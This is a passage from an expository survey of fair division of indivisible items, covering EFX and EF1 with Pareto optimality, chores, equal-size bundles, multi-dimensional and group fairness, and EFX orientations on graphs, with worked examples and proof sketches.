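| Agent 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In any EFX allocation, x and y must each be someone's only good. One such allocation gives x to agent 1, y to agent 2, {c, d, p} to agent 3 and {a, b, q} to agent 4, who value their bundles at 7, 7, 8 and 6. But agent 4 values b at 1, while agent 2 values it at 3. If agent 2 instead gets {b, c, q}, agent 3 gets {y, p} and agent 4 gets {a, d}, agent 2's value rises to 8 and nobody else's changes. The new allocation isn't EFX, because agent 4 values y alone at 7 and its own bundle at 6. By symmetry,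 only three combinations of values need checking, and a similar trade improves each of them.

Even a slightly relaxed version of EFX can be incompatible with PO. An allocation is α-EFX if each agent values her own bundle at least α times as much as any other bundle with any one good removed. For every α above 2/3, Mahabadi and colleagues give an instance with four agents, nine goods and positive values in which no allocation is both α-EFX and PO. It remains open whether there is some constant α > 0 for which an allocation with both properties always exists when all values are positive. If values can be zero, no such constant exists. In Plaut and Roughgarden's small example, both agents value the first good at 2. If they instead value it at a large number K, no PO allocation is better than 1/K-EFX.

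EFX and PO are compatible if all values are one of two fixed positive numbers, because maximizing the product of the agents' utilities then gives an allocation that satisfies both. They are also compatible when there are only two types of goods with positive values. *EFX and PO Allocation Exists for Two Types of Goods* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case whose running time grows only logarithmically with the number of goods.

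Deciding whether an allocation that is both EFX and PO exists is hard in general, even when there are at most three more goods than agents, a range in which EFX allocations always exist. *The Cost of EFX* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2026) proves that the problem in this range is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if envy must disappear whichever good is removed, and NP-hard if this is required only for goods that the envious agent values. In the same range, finding an EFX allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard, but finding one with the largest product of the agents' values takes polynomial time, because few bundles can contain more than one good. An algorithm can try every option for those bundles and then match the remaining agents to single goods.

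### Chores

The product of values has no useful counterpart for chores, and the price algorithm is hard to adapt. With goods, transfers and price increases always move a measure of progress in the same direction, which proves that the algorithm stops, but with chores they can move it in opposite directions. Whether an EF1 and PO allocation of additive chores always exists was therefore a major open question for years. *New Algorithms for the Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Garg, Murhekar and Qin, 2022) answered it for three agents.

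Mahara (2025), in *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, proved that an allocation that is both EF1 and fPO exists for any number of agents. The proof assigns each agent a weight and uses the allocations that minimize the weighted total cost, which are all fPO. Linear programming supplies a price for each chore. For any weights, some agent with a positive weight holds the cheapest bundle in at least one of these allocations. The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma then implies that, for some weights, every agent holds the cheapest bundle in some optimal allocation, though perhaps not the same one. After slightly changing the costs to avoid ties, Mahara uses an algorithm to find a single optimal allocation that is EF1 for all agents. The proof doesn't give an efficient algorithm in general, but Mahara found a polynomial-time one for EF1 and PO when the number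 of agents is fixed.

EFX is again harder to combine with efficiency. Garg and colleagues showed that an EFX and fPO allocation of chores may not exist even for two agents. For any number of agents from four up, He and Tao showed that EFX and PO can conflict even if each chore costs every agent one of two positive amounts. With four agents, costs of 1 and 4 are enough to cause a conflict.

### Bundles of equal size

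Sports teams in a draft usually pick the same number of players, and siblings who divide an inheritance may agree to take the same number of things. With this constraint, maximizing the product no longer guarantees EF1. Kawase and Mahara give an example in which two agents must take two goods each:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 22 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

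Giving a and b to agent 1 yields the largest product, 20 × 14 = 280. Agent 1 then envies agent 2 even after d is removed, because she values c alone at 21. Giving her a and c instead is EF1, with a product of 31 × 9 = 279.

Here, efficiency has to mean that no other allocation with equal bundle sizes is a Pareto improvement, because ordinary Pareto optimality (PO) can force unequal bundles. For example, if one agent values both of two goods and the other values neither, PO requires giving both to the first agent.

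Kawase and Mahara found polynomial-time algorithms for EF1 and fPO allocations with equal bundle sizes in two cases: when each agent has only two values for goods, and when there are at most two different valuations. In *Fair and Efficient Balanced Allocations for Additive Valuations*, Cookson, Shah and Verma proved that such allocations always exist for goods with additive valuations, with bundle sizes differing by at most one if the number of goods isn't a multiple of the number of agents. They choose the weights using the same lemma as Mahara. To combine the agents' different optimal allocations into one, they show that these allocations can be chosen so that an agent's bundle in one costs at least as much as her bundle in another after removing the latter's most expensive good.

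This theorem also implies the result without a size constraint. If we add enough goods that nobody values, we can extend any allocation of the original goods to one with equal bundle sizes.

### Beyond additive valuations

If valuations are submodular, so that a good adds less to a larger bundle, maximizing the product no longer ensures EF1. Caragiannis and co-authors proved that it still guarantees ½-EF1, meaning that each agent values their own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's bundle with some one good removed. Whether an allocation satisfying both EF1 and PO always exists remained open until July 2026, when two groups independently found cases where none does.

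*Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar, 2026) gives an example with two agents and six goods. Each good covers some of seven features, and a bundle's value is the number of different features it covers. The agents' valuations are the same except that goods e and f are swapped.

| Features covered | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
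| For agent 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| For agent 2 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

An agent who covers all seven features must have both a and b, so the other agent misses features 1 and 2 and has a value of at most 5. The agents also can't both have 6. If agent 1 has a and agent 2 has b, agent 1 needs {c, e}, {d, f} or {e, f} to reach 6, while agent 2 needs {c, f}, {d, e} or {e, f}, and each of agent 1's pairs shares a good with each of agent 2's. The same happens if they swap a and b. So every allocation either gives the agents values of 7 and 5 or is worse than one that does. Only two allocations give these values, one with {a, b, c, f} going to agent 1 and the other with {a, b, c, e} going to agent 2. In both, the agent with 5 values the other's bundle at 6 after any one good is removed, so neither allocation is EF1.

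Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *When One Good Is Not Enough*, give an example with two agents and eight goods of two types. An allocation is EF1 only if each agent gets four goods, but for every such allocation, both agents prefer some 3–5 split. Even α-approximate efficiency fails for any α above 23/24, because both agents can gain by more than a factor of 1/α.

Both counterexamples rely on goods that add nothing to some bundles. *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) changes the eight-good example so that every good always adds value. One EF1 allocation in the new example gives agent 1 a value of 46 and agent 2 a value of 50, but another allocation gives them 47 and 53.

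The smallest number of goods at which this conflict can arise between two agents depends on their valuations. A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. EFk allows the removal of up to k goods.

| Valuations of the two agents | EF1 + PO always exists up to | EFk + PO always exists up to |
|---|---|---|
| Both subadditive | 3 goods | 2k + 1 goods |
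| One subadditive, one additive | 4 goods | 3k + 1 goods |
| Both submodular | 5 goods | 4k + 1 goods |
| Both strictly increasing | 7 goods | not settled by these results |
| One submodular, one additive | any number | any number |

Each limit is exact, since a conflict is possible with one more good. Teh's proof for up to seven goods considers, for each agent, the bundle S that she values most among those that violate EF1 for her. Let T be the remaining goods. Any bundle she values more than S satisfies EF1 for her, so we call it safe. S with one more good is safe, and so is T without any one good. If both agents can get safe bundles, we can improve that allocation until it is PO, and the bundles stay safe because improvements never lower an agent's value. If they can't, every safe bundle of agent 1 overlaps with every safe bundle of agent 2. This requires at least one good in both agents'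 S, two in each combination of one agent's S and the other's T, and three in both agents' T, for a total of at least eight.

For two agents with submodular valuations, there is always a PO allocation that is ⅔-EF1, but this fraction can't be raised above ¾, even with seven goods. Efficiency can be relaxed instead, keeping EF1 exact. For subadditive valuations, Barman and Mashbat Suzuki showed that there is always an EF1 allocation such that no other allocation more than doubles every agent's value. For two agents, they lowered this factor from 2 to √2, and Mackenzie and Suzuki proved that it can't be lowered further. With three agents, deciding whether an EF1 and PO allocation exists is NP-hard, even if each valuation counts covered features as above.

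For some submodular valuations, EF1 is compatible with PO but not with fPO. Mackenzie and Suzuki showed this for agents who agree on a weight for each good but can each use only certain combinations of goods. In such cases, price algorithms can't find an EF1 allocation, because the allocations they find are always fPO.

Fairness and efficiency can conflict much more severely when the costs of chores are not additive. Suppose two agents divide two errands in town. Agent 1 minds only the trip, so one errand costs her 1 and both together also cost 1, while agent 2 has a cost of 1 for each errand. If agent 1 has one errand, she can take the other at no extra cost, so in every PO allocation one agent does both. That agent still has a cost of 1 after dropping either errand, while the other agent's empty bundle would cost her 0, so the allocation violates every constant-factor relaxation of EF1.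 With k + 1 errands, the same argument rules out every such relaxation of EFk.

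## What if each agent judges bundles by several measures?

So far, each agent has valued a bundle with a single number. But a team that shares out servers may care separately about processing power, memory and bandwidth, and extra memory doesn't make up for too little bandwidth. *Simultaneously Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2025) models this by giving each good a value in each of L dimensions. An agent's value for a bundle in one dimension is the sum of its goods' values there, so she may envy another agent in one dimension but not in another.

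### One removal for each dimension, or one for all

With L dimensions, envy-freeness up to c goods (EFc) can mean two things. An allocation is weak simultaneous EFc, or weak sEFc, if in each dimension any agent's envy of another disappears after removing at most c goods from the other's bundle. The goods removed may differ between dimensions. Strong sEFc requires one set of at most c goods whose removal ends the agent's envy in all dimensions. The weak condition suits cases where each dimension is a different person's opinion, and the strong one suits a single agent with several needs. Strong sEFc implies weak sEFc, and weak sEFc implies strong sEF(Lc), because the L sets contain at most Lc goods in total.

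Even two agents with identical valuations may have no weak sEF1 allocation. Kawase and co-authors credit this example to *Fair Division with Allocator's Preference* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2023):

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of the two agents gets at least two of the three goods. For any two goods, there is a dimension in which both are worth 1 and the third is worth 0. In that dimension, the other agent's bundle is worth 0, while the first agent's bundle is still worth at least 1 after any one good is removed, so the other agent still envies her.

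With two dimensions, an allocation can be weak sEF1 without being strong sEF1:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

EF1 in dimension 1 requires that x and y go to different agents, and EF1 in dimension 2 requires that x and z go to different agents. So one agent gets x and the other gets y and z. The agent with x can end her envy in dimension 1 by removing y, and in dimension 2 by removing z, but she can't end both by removing a single item. This instance therefore has no strong sEF1 allocation.

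### How many removals may be necessary

For the weak condition, c must grow at least in proportion to √L. The proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows, and any two columns, agree in exactly half of their positions. Such a matrix H exists whenever its size r is a power of two, and we can choose it so that its first column contains only +1s. We replace every −1 in H with 0 and treat the columns as goods and the rows as dimensions. Both agents have the resulting values.

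Given an allocation, let uⱼ be +1 if agent 1 has good j and −1 if agent 2 has it, and let s be the sum of the uⱼ. Let dₖ be the difference between the two bundles' values in dimension k. Then 2dₖ = (Hu)ₖ + s. The squares of the entries of Hu add up to r². The entries themselves add up to ru₁, because every column except the first sums to zero. Hence

4(d₁² + … + dᵣ²) = r² + 2sru₁ + rs² = r² + rs(s ± 2).

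Since r is even, s is even, so s(s ± 2) is never negative. The squares dₖ² therefore sum to at least r²/4, and some |dₖ| is at least √r/2. If r is the smallest power of two above 4c², this difference exceeds c. Each good is worth at most 1, so removing c goods cannot end the envy. The instance has at most 8c² dimensions.

For the strong condition, c must be at least L/2. Suppose two agents divide L = 2c + 1 goods, each worth 1 in its own dimension and 0 in all others. One agent gets at least c + 1 goods. The other has nothing in those dimensions, so she stops envying only when all of those goods are removed. Every allocation of all L goods is still weak sEF1, since each dimension contains only one good of any value.

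### How many removals are enough

Two agents can always reach strong sEF(2L − 1), in polynomial time. Let xⱼ be the fraction of good j that agent 1 gets, and let vᵢₖ(j) be agent i's value for it in dimension k. If the agents may split goods, neither envies the other as long as, for every k,

- Σⱼ v₁ₖ(j)(2xⱼ − 1) ≥ 0 for agent 1, and
- Σⱼ v₂ₖ(j)(1 − 2xⱼ) ≥ 0 for agent 2.

Splitting every good in half satisfies all 2L inequalities. Kawase and co-authors keep 2L − 1 of them as constraints and maximize the left side of the remaining one, which is then at least 0. This is a linear program, so it has an optimal solution at a corner of the region the constraints allow. With m goods there are m variables, so at least m independent constraints hold with equality at a corner. At most 2L − 1 of those are envy constraints. The others have the form xⱼ = 0 or xⱼ = 1, so at most 2L − 1 goods are split.

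Each split good then goes to the agent with the larger fraction, and to agent 1 if the fractions are equal. Agent 1's inequality in dimension k now reads

Σ over A₁ of v₁ₖ(j)(2xⱼ − 1) ≥ Σ over A₂ of v₁ₖ(j)(1 − 2xⱼ).

The left side is at most agent 1's value for her own bundle. The right side is at least her value for the goods that agent 2 got whole, since her values for the split goods are nonnegative. Removing the split goods from agent 2's bundle therefore eliminates agent 1's envy in every dimension, and the same argument works for agent 2. With L = 1, the guarantee is ordinary EF1.

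If the agents have identical valuations, their two inequalities for each dimension together force equality. This leaves L constraints and at most L split goods, so the result is strong sEFL. In the two-dimensional example, one corner gives agent 1 all of x and a quarter each of y and z. Rounding gives her x and leaves y and z to agent 2. Her envy ends if both y and z are removed, and we saw that removing one good is never enough in this example.

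Rounding in this way fails for three agents, even in one dimension. Suppose all three value one large good at 2(m − 1) and each of the other m − 1 goods at 1. Splitting the large good equally between agents 1 and 2 and giving the other goods to agent 3 is envy-free. But if rounding gives the large good to agent 1, agent 2 has nothing and still envies agent 3 after m − 2 goods are removed from agent 3's bundle.

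Kawase and co-authors get around this by first giving each agent a reserve. For each dimension, each of the n agents receives the (n − 1)²L remaining goods that she values most in that dimension. A linear program then divides the rest without envy, and a corner solution splits at most n(n − 1)L goods. Dividing those evenly deprives an agent of at most (n − 1)²L goods she might have received, each worth no more to her, in any dimension, than any good in her reserve for that dimension. Her envy of another agent therefore ends once that agent's reserves and split goods are removed, which is fewer than n²L² goods. So a strong sEF(n²L²) allocation always exists, however many goods there are, and the method takes polynomial time.

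*Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies how much total value one allocation can secure in every dimension. Suppose there are eleven goods, each worth 1 to agent 1 in dimension 1, 1 to agent 2 in dimension 2, and nothing otherwise. Giving every good to one agent yields a total of 11 in that agent's dimension, but each good counts in only one dimension, so every allocation leaves some dimension with at most 5. With L dimensions, some allocation reaches at least 1/L of the best total in every dimension, less the value of at most one good. No fraction above 1/L can be guaranteed.

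### Deciding and checking

Deciding whether a weak sEF1 allocation exists is strongly NP-complete even for two agents with identical binary valuations, if the number of dimensions is unlimited. The proof reduces from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that no triple in a given list is all true or all false. Each variable becomes a good, and each triple becomes a dimension in which its three goods are worth 1 and all others 0. If one agent held all three goods, the other would have value 0 in that dimension and would still envy the remaining value of 2 after one good was removed. A split of two and one is EF1. The weak sEF1 allocations therefore correspond exactly to the solutions of the original problem.

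Deciding whether a strong sEF1 allocation exists is weakly NP-complete even for two agents with identical valuations in two dimensions, although the values in this result are not binary. The reduction from PARTITION adds two goods, each worth more than all the ordinary goods together in one dimension and nothing in the other. Each agent must get one of these two goods, and the single removal that strong sEF1 allows must be used on it, so the ordinary goods must split exactly evenly. A weak sEF1 allocation, however, always exists for two agents and two dimensions.

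Checking whether a proposed allocation is weak sEFc is easy, because in each dimension it is enough to remove the c goods that the envious agent values most and test whether envy remains. For strong sEFc, the check is strongly NP-complete if c is part of the input, even for two agents with identical binary valuations. The proof uses another NP-complete problem: given n workers, n machines, n shifts and a list of t permitted worker–machine–shift combinations, decide whether some n of them use each worker, machine and shift exactly once.

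Let each worker, machine and shift be a dimension. Agent 2 holds one good for each of the t combinations, worth 1 in that combination's three dimensions. Agent 1 holds a single good worth 1 in every dimension. If c = t − n, removing up to c goods leaves at least n combinations, and agent 1 stops envying agent 2 only if no dimension appears in more than one of them. The remaining goods then form the schedule we wanted. If c is fixed, one can try every set of c goods. If n and L are also fixed and the values are small, dynamic programming can decide whether a suitable allocation exists.

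### An allocator with her own preferences

Two dimensions also arise when the person dividing the goods has views of her own. Bu and colleagues give the example of a parent who is dividing companies and houses between two children and thinks the elder would run the companies better. In their model, the allocator has a value for each good in each agent's hands. An allocation is doubly EF1 if it is EF1 both by the agents' values and by the allocator's, which is weak sEF1 with L = 2. They illustrate the difficulty with three goods:

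| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own values | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's own values | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Allocator's values for agent 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Allocator's values for agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the agents take turns picking their favorite remaining good, agent 1 gets x and y and agent 2 gets z. This is EF1 by their own values. But the allocator thinks z is worth nothing to agent 2, so by the allocator's values agent 2 should envy agent 1 even after one good is removed from agent 1's bundle. Taking turns by the allocator's values gives y and z to agent 1 and x to agent 2, who doesn't value x. Giving y to agent 1 and x and z to agent 2 is EF1 by both the agents' values and the allocator's.

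Two agents always have a doubly EF1 allocation, even if valuations are monotone rather than additive. Bu and colleagues prove this using graph coloring. Each vertex is a possible bundle for agent 1, and an edge joins two bundles if they share at most one good and together leave out at most one. An agent who envies the other in one allocation would not if the bundles were swapped, and EF1 allows for the shared or omitted good. So for each of the four valuations, two per agent, at least one end of every edge gives an EF1 allocation. If every allocation failed EF1 for some valuation, we could color each vertex by a valuation for which it fails, and no edge would join two vertices of the same color. But Bu and colleagues use topology to prove that four colors are not enough when there are three or more goods. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for additive valuations.

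For any number n of agents, a doubly EF1 allocation exists if the allocator values each good the same whoever gets it. If the goods are sorted by her values and split into consecutive blocks of n, any allocation that gives each agent one good from each block is EF1 by her values. Siddharth Barman and Arpita Biswas's variant of envy-cycle elimination allocates the goods block by block so that the result is also EF1 for the agents.

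An allocator may instead want the allocation with the highest total by her own values among those that are EF1 for the agents. For two agents, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible total, and guaranteeing more than half is NP-hard.

### Bundles for groups

The members of a family share their week in a cottage but may disagree about which week is best. *Almost Envy-Freeness in Group Resource Allocation* (Kyropoulou, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) studies EF1 when each bundle goes to a group and every member judges it by her own values. An agent with L dimensions is equivalent to a group of L members, and weak sEFc is equivalent to EFc for every member. If groups differ in size, we can add members who value nothing to the smaller ones. So the three-dimensional example above is also an example of two groups of three people with no EF1 allocation.

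Kawase and co-authors left open whether weak sEF1 is always possible with two dimensions and three or more agents. The answer is no, as Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2025), in *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups*, showed with three couples and five goods:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple F, partners 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Couple S, partners 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
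| Couple T, partners 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Everyone values three goods. If a couple received none of the goods one partner values, at least two of them would be in another couple's bundle, and she would envy that bundle even after one good was removed. Only good 5 is valued by both partners in a couple, so a couple with a single good must have good 5. With five goods for three couples, one couple therefore has good 5 alone and the others have two goods each. Goods 1 to 4 can be split into pairs in three ways, and for each split there is one couple in which one partner values both goods in one pair and the other partner values both goods in the other. If that couple holds one of the pairs, one partner has nothing she values. If it holds good 5, each partner has a value of 1 and envies a pair worth 4 to her, or 2 after one good is removed.

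Such cases seem rare in practice. Gölz and Yaghoubizade took 254 problems from Spliddit with at least four agents and paired the agents into couples. An EF1 allocation existed in all of the more than 13,000 resulting instances. EFX allocations existed for 96% of pairings on average, and exactly envy-free ones for 44%.

### Discrepancy

General bounds on c come from discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can color points in two colors. Given N subsets of the points, one can always color the points so that every subset is within order √N of an even split, no matter how many points there are. If the points are goods, the colors are bundles and each subset contains the goods that one person wants, an even coloring is a division in which nobody feels much envy. The linear program above guarantees only order N, because the errors from rounding the split goods may all add up, whereas a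 careful coloring makes them partly cancel.

*Almost Envy-Freeness for Groups* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2021) uses a version with more colors to prove that, however N people are divided into groups, there is an allocation that is envy-free up to order √N goods. A polynomial-time algorithm finds such an allocation. Finding one with envy of a smaller order is NP-hard, even if an exactly envy-free allocation exists.

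Their lower bounds were conclusive only for a constant number of groups, so much better guarantees might have been possible for many small groups. *Bad News for Couples* (Dupré la Tour, 2026) ruled this out. In its instances, each good is worth 1 to one partner in each couple and 0 to the other, so the partners' values for any bundle add up to its size. If the allocation is EFc for both partners, no other bundle can have over 2c more goods than theirs. This holds for every couple, so all bundles have nearly the same size. If a bundle had too many of the goods one partner wants, that partner would envy it, and if it had too few, it would have too many of the goods the other partner wants. Every bundle must therefore contain close to an equal share of the goods each person wants. *Tight Lower Bound for Multicolor Discrepancy* (Manurangsi and Meka, 2025) had already shown that for some collections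 of goods, any such division has an error of at least order √N.

For n agents and L ≥ 2 dimensions, these results show that c of order √(nL) is both necessary and sufficient for weak sEFc. Combining the removals for the L dimensions also gives a strong guarantee of order L√(nL), which is far below n²L² for large n and L. However, the lower bound for couples has a small constant, so it rules out EF1 only for more than 9,217 couples. For small numbers of couples, the five-good example is much more informative.

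Proportionality is easier to approximate. Gölz and Yaghoubizade gave a polynomial-time algorithm for an fPO allocation among groups that satisfies PROP1 for the first member of each group, PROP2 for the second, and so on. If we treat an agent's L measures as the L members of a group, every agent is within L goods of her proportional share in each measure, no matter how many agents there are. The algorithm starts with a fractional allocation that gives everyone a proportional share and repeatedly makes final the assignment of any good that one group holds whole. Once a group's remaining fractions add up to at most i goods and i of its members still have a guarantee, the algorithm stops maintaining the guarantee of the i-th, who can lose at most i goods' worth.

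If groups have three members, it may be impossible to satisfy PROP1 for everyone. In Gölz and Yaghoubizade's example, five groups divide nine goods, and each good is worthless to one member of every group. Some group gets at most one good, so one of its members gets nothing she values. They conjecture that a PROP1 allocation always exists for groups of two. For groups of three, deciding whether an EF1 or PROP1 allocation exists is NP-complete even with binary valuations.

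For large groups, an allocation can be required to be fair to only some of the members. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2017), in *Democratic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, proved that two groups of any size have an allocation that is EF1 for at least half the members of each, and that no larger fraction can be guaranteed.

### Fairness to individuals and to groups

Sometimes each member of a group gets her own goods, but the groups also compare what they get. For example, every paper submitted to a conference needs good reviewers, and each subject track expects reviewers as good as those of the other tracks. *For One and All* (Scarlett, Teh and Zick, 2023) studies allocations that satisfy both EF1 between individuals and a weighted form of EF1 between groups. A group's value is the sum of its members' values for their own goods. This value, divided by the number of members, must be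 at least the group's value for another group's goods after removing some good, divided by that other group's size.

Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness, even if everyone has the same valuation. Suppose two groups of two people divide goods worth 100, 100, 1 and 1. Giving each person one good is EFX between individuals, but if one group gets both large goods, the other group still envies it after any one good is removed. EF1 between individuals is also not always compatible with EFX between groups. With goods worth 100, 1, 1 and 1, EF1 between individuals requires that each person get one good. The group without the large good then has a total of 2, and it envies the other group's 101 even after a good worth 1 is removed.

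When all valuations are identical, Scarlett and co-authors can achieve individual EFX and group EF1 together in polynomial time. They first form one bundle per person with the greedy rule for EQX, which also ensures EFX because the valuations are identical. They then treat each bundle as a single good, worth the amount by which it exceeds the least valuable bundle. The groups take turns choosing bundles, in proportion to their sizes. By EFX, a bundle's excess is at most the value of any good in it, so a group guarantee up to one bundle's excess is also a guarantee up to one good.

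If valuations differ between groups but not within them, EF1 is possible for both individuals and groups. At each turn, a member with the fewest goods in the group with the fewest goods per member picks her favorite remaining good. With arbitrary additive valuations, the same procedure still guarantees EF1 for individuals. But members of a group may disagree about what another group's goods are worth, so Scarlett and colleagues use the average of their values. By that measure, each group gets at least a third of what group EF1 requires, and it is unknown whether a better fraction is possible.

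## What if each item matters to only two agents?

So far, any agent might value any item, but often an item is useful to only two agents. A gas pipeline benefits the two countries it connects, and a match in a sports league takes place at the home ground of one of the two teams. George Christodoulou, Amos Fiat, Elias Koutsoupias and Alkmini Sgouritsa proposed a model of such cases in 2023. Each agent is a vertex of a graph, and each good is an edge between the only two agents who may value it above 0. In a simple graph, two agents share at most one good, while in a multigraph they can share several.

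An orientation must give each good to one of the two agents it matters to, while a free allocation may give it to anyone, including agents who have no use for it. Orientations avoid this waste, and sometimes they are the only option. For example, a match between two teams can't be played at a third team's ground. The distinction matters most for EFX.

### Four agents and six goods

Suppose there are four agents and each pair shares one good, so the graph is the complete graph on four vertices. Agents 1 and 2 both value their shared good at 1, and agents 3 and 4 both value theirs at 1. The other four goods are worth 0 to everyone.

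In an orientation, one of agents 1 and 2 gets the good they share, and one of agents 3 and 4 gets theirs. By symmetry, we can assume that agents 1 and 3 get them. Agent 2 then has nothing she values and envies agent 1. If agent 1 held a second good, agent 2 would still envy her after that good was removed, so EFX allows agent 1 only one good, and likewise agent 3. But agents 1 and 3 also share a good, which an orientation must give to one of them, so no orientation is EFX.

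A free allocation avoids the problem by giving all four worthless goods to agent 2. Nobody envies her, and agents 1 and 3 each keep one good.

Suppose instead that the worthless goods are worth 0.1 to the agents who share them. By the same argument, no orientation is EFX, because agent 2 gets at most 0.2 and envies agent 1. Giving a good to an outsider now wastes it, so every Pareto optimal allocation is an orientation. This instance therefore has no allocation that is both EFX and PO.

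Both versions depend on removing goods that the envious agent doesn't value. The original definition of EFX considers removing only goods she does value. Under that definition, every orientation of a simple graph is both EFX and EF1, because each other agent's bundle contains at most one good that she values.

### EFX with free allocations

Christodoulou and co-authors proved that every simple graph has an EFX allocation, for any number of agents and any monotone valuations. The journal version is *Envy-Freeness up to Any Good Allocations on Graphs*. *A Complete Landscape of EFX Allocations on Graphs* (2024) adapted their algorithm to simple graphs in which an agent may like some of her items and dislike others. The adapted algorithm finds an EFX allocation in polynomial time if the chore removed from an envious agent's bundle must be one she dislikes.

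Multigraphs are harder, because two agents who share several goods can divide them in many ways. Researchers first settled special cases. Afshinmehr, Danaei and colleagues (2026) proved in *EFX allocations and orientations on bipartite multi-graphs* that an EFX allocation always exists for monotone valuations if the graph is bipartite, meaning that we can split the agents into two groups so that no two agents in the same group share a good.

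Afshinmehr, Ashuri and colleagues (2026), in *EFX Allocations Exist on Multi-Graphs*, then proved that EFX allocations exist for all multigraphs when valuations are cancelable. A valuation is cancelable if removing the same good from two bundles always leaves the more valuable bundle more valuable. Additive valuations are cancelable, and so are valuations that sum item values up to a cap.

Their algorithm takes polynomial time and has three phases.

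1. **Cut.** For each pair of agents, cut the goods they share into two bundles, either of which would satisfy one of the two agents in the EFX sense. The other agent will get the bundle she prefers. Prepare a second cut with the roles reversed, and decide later which one to use.
2. **Pick.** Let each agent in turn pick her favorite available bundle. If agent i envies j and j envies k, let each agent along the chain take the bundle she envies, and let the last one pick again. Repeat until no agent who envies someone is herself the object of envy.
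3. **Complete.** Let the agents whom nobody envies collect their parts of the other goods they share. An agent whom somebody envies can't take anything more, so give her remaining parts to agents who don't value them, usually to the one who envies her.

The last phase does not make an envied agent envious, because she prefers her bundle to all the parts she gives up combined. Otherwise, the algorithm would let her take those parts and give her old bundle to the agent who envied it. In the four-agent example, the good shared by agents 1 and 3 goes to agent 2 or 4 in this way. The full proof also covers cases in which such gifts would create new envy.

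### Bipartite graphs and colorings

*On the Structure of EFX Orientations on Graphs* (Zeng and Mehta, 2025) gives a short proof that every bipartite simple graph has an EFX orientation. Call the two sides A and B. Each agent in A takes her favorite of the goods she shares, and each remaining good goes to the agent in B who shares it. Agents on the same side share no goods, so the picks don't conflict and no one envies anyone on her own side. An agent in A doesn't envy anyone in B, because each agent in B holds at most one good that she values, and she values her own pick at least as much. An agent in B may envy someone in A, but EFX allows this because that agent has only one good.

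Zeng and Mehta asked which other graphs have an EFX orientation whatever the agents' values. Their answer uses the chromatic number, the smallest number of colors needed to color the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. Bipartite graphs have a chromatic number of at most 2. In every graph with a chromatic number of 4 or more, the agents can have values for which no EFX orientation exists.

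The proof generalizes the four-agent example. Choose any k goods that have no agents in common, and suppose each is worth 1 to both of its agents and all other goods are worth 0. Each of the k goods goes to one of its two agents, and the other envies her. If two recipients shared a worthless good, nobody could take it. We must therefore be able to choose one agent from each of the k pairs so that no two share a good. In the complete graph on four vertices, this is impossible for k = 2. By a theorem of Thomassen and Zang, every graph with a chromatic number of at least 4 contains a version of this graph in which paths with an odd number of edges may replace single edges. Replacing edges in this way preserves the failure.

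Some graphs with chromatic number 3 always have an EFX orientation, but others don't. A triangle always has one, but two triangles that share a vertex may not. Zeng and Mehta left open which graphs always have an orientation that is both EFX and PO.

### Why deciding is hard

Christodoulou and co-authors proved that deciding whether an EFX orientation exists is NP-complete, even if each good is worth the same to both its agents and all values are 0 or 1. To see why, consider a group of agents connected by goods worth 1. If these goods contain a cycle, everyone in the group can get one of them, so nobody in the group envies anyone else in it. Otherwise they form a tree, which has one fewer good than agents, so at least one agent, whom we call the root, gets nothing she values.

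The root envies every agent with whom she shares a good worth 1, so those agents can't hold any other good. If a worthless good joins two such agents, neither can receive it, whether the same root envies both or different roots do. Zeng and Mehta showed that an EFX orientation exists if and only if we can choose one root in each tree so that no worthless good joins two envied agents.

Choosing roots can encode a logic problem. 3-SAT asks whether we can set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list contains at least one true literal. A literal is a variable x or its negation "not x". Blažej, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Graph Structures in EFX Orientation*, turn a restricted version of 3-SAT into a graph as follows.

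- **Variables.** For each variable, two agents called x and not-x share a good worth 1. The variable is true if x is the root and false if not-x is.
- **Clauses.** For each clause, goods worth 1 connect five agents in a path: c₁, c₂, g, h, c₃. A worthless good joins c₂ to h, and another joins g to c₃. If g were the root, she would envy c₂ and h, who share a worthless good. If h were the root, she would envy g and c₃, who also share one. The root must therefore be c₁, c₂ or c₃, which stand for the three literals in the clause.
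- **Links.** A worthless good joins c₂ to the agent for the first literal, c₁ to the agent for the second, and h to the agent for the third.

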